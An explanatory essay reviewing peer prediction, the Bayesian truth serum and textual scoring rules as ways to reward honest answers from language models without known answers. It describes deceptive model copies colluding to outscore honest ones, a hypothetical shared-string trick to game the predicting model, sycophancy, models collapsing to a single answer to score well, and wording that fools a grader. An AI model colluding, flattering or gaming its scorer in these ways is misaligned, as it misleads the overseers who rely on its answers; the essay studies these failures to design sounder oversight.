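Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, rewards an answer for helping to predict someone else's. One version gives the first respondent

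score = ln(chance of the second answer, given the first) − ln(chance of the second answer)

Before hearing any answers, an observer who shares the engineers' starting belief gives a 25% chance that a particular engineer will answer "fail". Hearing another engineer answer "fail" raises that to 34%. An engineer who answers "fail" scores ln(0.34 ÷ 0.25) = 0.31 if a second engineer also answers "fail", and −0.13 otherwise. An engineer who expects the dam to fail has an expected score of 0.020 for saying so and −0.018 for answering "survive".

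The original version requires the organizer to know these probabilities, and it can pay people more for some dishonest agreements than for honesty. For example, if all the reviewers of a journal agree to reject every paper, their reports always match. In 2014, Gao and colleagues tested a simple version with people who played it repeatedly and could see what each outcome would pay. The players soon coordinated on untruthful reports that paid more, while people who received a fixed payment were more honest. However, the experiment favoured the fixed payment, because coordinating was easy and telling the truth took no effort.

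### A small model that predicts larger ones

A language model can supply the probabilities that the organizer would otherwise have to know. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used this to score models without knowing the right answers:

1. Several models answer the same question, usually with written reasoning.
2. A separate model, which can be much smaller, computes the probability of one model's answer.
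3. It computes that probability again after reading another model's answer.
4. The other model's score is the increase in log probability, averaged over all such pairings.

To test peer prediction as a training reward, the researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy, even though the predicting model had only 135 million parameters. Training it on the direct verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

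Qiu and colleagues also report that the method resists deception better when the predicting model is much weaker than the models it scores. Judges that graded answers directly did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the difference in size was more than a hundredfold. They suggest that a weak model can't solve the problem alone, so it relies heavily on the answer it has read, and a misleading answer does more damage to its prediction.

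The advantage varies widely. In 36 pairings of predicting and answering models, an honest copy outscored a deceptive copy of the same model on 44% to 81% of questions. Across subjects, the correlation between peer prediction scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method is meant for questions without known answers, yet it works best in mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models' starting beliefs may differ less in technical subjects.

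Collusion is the other difficulty. With four copies of Llama and a 7-billion-parameter predicting model, the deceptive copies outscored the honest ones when at least two were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues reply that with a much smaller predicting model, the scores could sometimes still favour honesty when three of the four were deceptive. With the smaller model, a single copy also gained on average by switching to honesty, whatever the others did. They list collusion as an unsolved problem.

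That reply helps less when the participants are copies of one model, because training changes them all together. Qiu and colleagues prove that no other equilibrium scores higher than honesty, but the proof assumes that the predicting model's probabilities are the true ones, and an ordinary small model's are not. If every copy ended its answer with the same odd string of characters, a small model would give the string a very low probability at first and a much higher one after it had appeared once. All the copies would then score well without providing any information about the question.

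The model had little chance to discover such a trick in the training experiment, because the researchers scored a fixed set of answers before training. Qiu and colleagues interpret the result as evidence of robustness to optimization pressure, but a harder test would let the model keep generating new answers and train on their scores.

### A truth serum against flattery

Language models often change their answers to match what a user seems to believe, a habit called sycophancy. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, tried to reduce it with the Bayesian truth serum. They wrote 1,000 true-or-false questions, each with a user's opinion attached, and used 800 for training. SmolLM3-3B wrote 64 replies to each question, and each reply gave an answer and predicted the percentage of people who would answer "true". The researchers trained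 the model with GRPO, using each reply's truth-serum score within its group of 64 as the reward.

On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the prompt included the user's opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy with the opinion included rose from 80% to 93%. Training on the correct answers reduced changes about as much, to 5%, and raised accuracy slightly more. Another method that needs correct answers reduced changes to 1% with about an eightieth of the computing.

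The results were much weaker on other models. With the same questions, Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 showed no significant reduction in sycophancy. Phi-3 improved significantly under one of two prompts, but only after the researchers hand-picked an earlier version of the trained model.

It is also unclear whether the truth serum caused the improvement. Rewarding only the predictions reduced the rate of changed answers by 14 percentage points, compared with 19 for the full reward, even though the prediction score doesn't depend on which answer the model gives. Mytsyk and colleagues can't explain this, but one of their guesses is that the prompt itself discouraged flattery by telling the model that surprisingly common answers earn a reward. A variant of the serum with a stronger guarantee for small groups didn't reduce sycophancy at all.

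In two training runs, the model ended up giving the same answer to every question. One run used the information score alone, and the other trained Phi-3 with the full reward. Such a model never changes its answer under pressure, so it scores as perfectly free of sycophancy on the main measure. The problem shows up only in its accuracy, which fell to about 50% and can't be measured without correct answers.

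Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, in a large group, no such agreement on an answering rule can earn a higher information score than honesty. They also prove that a group earns zero if its members all give the same answer and predict that they will. But a score of zero doesn't move the model away from agreement, because GRPO leaves the model unchanged when all 64 replies earn the same score. Replies can even earn a positive score while the model is moving toward full agreement. If 90% of replies say "true" while the average prediction is still 70%, "true" earns ln(0.9 ÷ 0.7) = 0.25.

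A group that always gives the opposite of its real answer also earns as much as an honest one. The reply to this is more convincing, since chat models start out close to honest and any mixture of honest and inverted answers earns less than always giving one or the other. Training would therefore have to pass through lower rewards before the models always inverted their answers.

### When the respondents are copies

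The truth serum treats 64 replies from one model as if they came from 64 people with separate evidence. The replies vary, but they all come from the same training and share its errors. Mytsyk and colleagues accept that their reward draws out what the model believes and would preserve a mistaken belief. That is reasonable when the aim is to stop flattery, but it is a serious limitation when the aim is to find out whether the dam will survive.

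The serum could also fail if a model predicts its own answers too well. If every copy predicted exactly what share of the group would give each answer, the ratio of actual to predicted shares would be 1 and every answer would earn ln 1 = 0. Mytsyk and colleagues argue that a model can't compute in a single reply how often it would give each answer, though more capable models may come closer.

Using different models helps only if their errors differ. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, took 25 answers from each of five open models and compared several ways of combining them. One was the "surprisingly popular" rule, which picks the answer that is more common than the models predicted. None of the methods consistently beat a single answer. Reversing the surprisingly popular rule gave the right answer 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions from Humanity's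 Last Exam, but did about as well as chance on the other sets of questions.

Models can agree even when there is no right answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed them random strings of characters and asked them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models agreed well above chance, with correlations of up to 0.35. A mechanism that rewards one model for predicting another's answers could therefore reward a shared habit.

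On reasoning problems, by contrast, agreement can be very informative. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used several models to help choose among 12 candidate answers to each problem. Agreement between different models picked the right answer more often than the alternative methods did on every test that wasn't already close to solved. The paper attributes this to the models making different errors. There are many ways to get a hard calculation wrong, so models that agree on the result are probably right. Agreement is weaker evidence when a popular misconception could lead the models to the same wrong answer.

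### Scoring written judgments

Experts often give their judgments in prose, which a scoring rule can't score directly. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, used a language model to turn prose into reports that a rule can score. Their data were students' reviews of each other's homework, and they treated the instructor's review as the truth. The method therefore needs a reference answer, but that answer can be in prose.

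The language model first extracts a list of points from the instructor's reviews, such as whether a proof's base case is correct. For each point, it decides whether a student's review agrees, disagrees or doesn't comment. A proper scoring rule then compares these reports with the instructor's view. If the student's review doesn't comment on a point, the rule treats that as a report of how often the point is true across submissions.

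Suppose 40% of submissions have a correct base case. Under one such rule, a student scores 0.5 for not mentioning the base case, 1 for praising it correctly and 0.17 for praising it mistakenly. A student who praises every base case without reading it averages 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.17 = 0.5, the same as a student who never mentions it.

Lu and colleagues chose the proper scoring rules whose scores best matched the instructor's marks for the reviews. Across 516 reviews from two classes, these scores correlated with those marks at 0.72, compared with 0.29 for an earlier version that hadn't been fitted to the marks.

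Honesty is still the best strategy for students even if the language model used as the grader extracts the wrong points, provided that it reads the instructor's reviews correctly and has less than a 50% chance of reversing the meaning of any possible student review. The second condition may well hold for ordinary student prose. But a model trained against the grader might find unusual wording that the grader reliably misreads, and then the guarantee would no longer apply.

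The method also assumes that a reviewer either knows whether a point is true or has no information beyond the general rate. This fits the homework reviews, in which students rarely expressed doubt, but it leaves out uncertain judgments such as "the base case is probably correct", which matter most for eliciting probabilities.

### Seed questions instead

The classical model of expert elicitation handles questions with no known answer by weighting experts according to their scores on seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows. Experts therefore can't raise their scores by agreeing with one another. But the method assumes that skill on seed questions carries over to questions with no known answer.

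Researchers can't test that assumption directly on questions that never get an answer. They can only test whether skill carries over from one set of checkable questions to another. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024) describes one such study, in which 170 people took cognitive tests and each made forecasts on 15 questions from past tournaments. Researchers can compare the test scores with forecasting skill only because the forecasts have outcomes.

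There is fairly good evidence that performance on seed questions, whose answers are known, predicts performance on other questions in the same field. Colson and Cooke found that weighting experts by their performance on some seed questions usually improved the combined forecast on others. The evidence is weaker across subjects. In Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues' trial, the best model on two tasks was the worst on another, and Renda and colleagues' models were overconfident about health but underconfident about salaries. Calibration training only partly carries over to unfamiliar questions. Testing a method on one set of questions can also be badly misleading. A developer who tested the surprisingly popular rule only on Humanity's Last Exam would have concluded that the reverse of the rule was an excellent way to identify correct answers.

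Peer scoring also depends on this assumption. Qiu and colleagues advise choosing the predicting model by testing candidates on tasks with known answers, and Mytsyk and colleagues needed correct answers to notice that a model had collapsed. Both methods rely on checkable questions to show that the mechanism is working, and on the assumption that it will keep working on questions that can't be checked.

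Random checks are safer where they are possible. A developer could pay specialists to investigate a small random sample of a model's answers and reward the model based only on those. The model would then have an incentive to be honest on every question that might be sampled, but not on questions it could recognize as ones nobody would ever check.

The missing experiment would use questions that are expensive but possible to answer. Researchers could treat these questions as unanswerable while they train or weight models, once with seed questions and once with peer scores. They could then pay to find the answers and see which method gave better probabilities.
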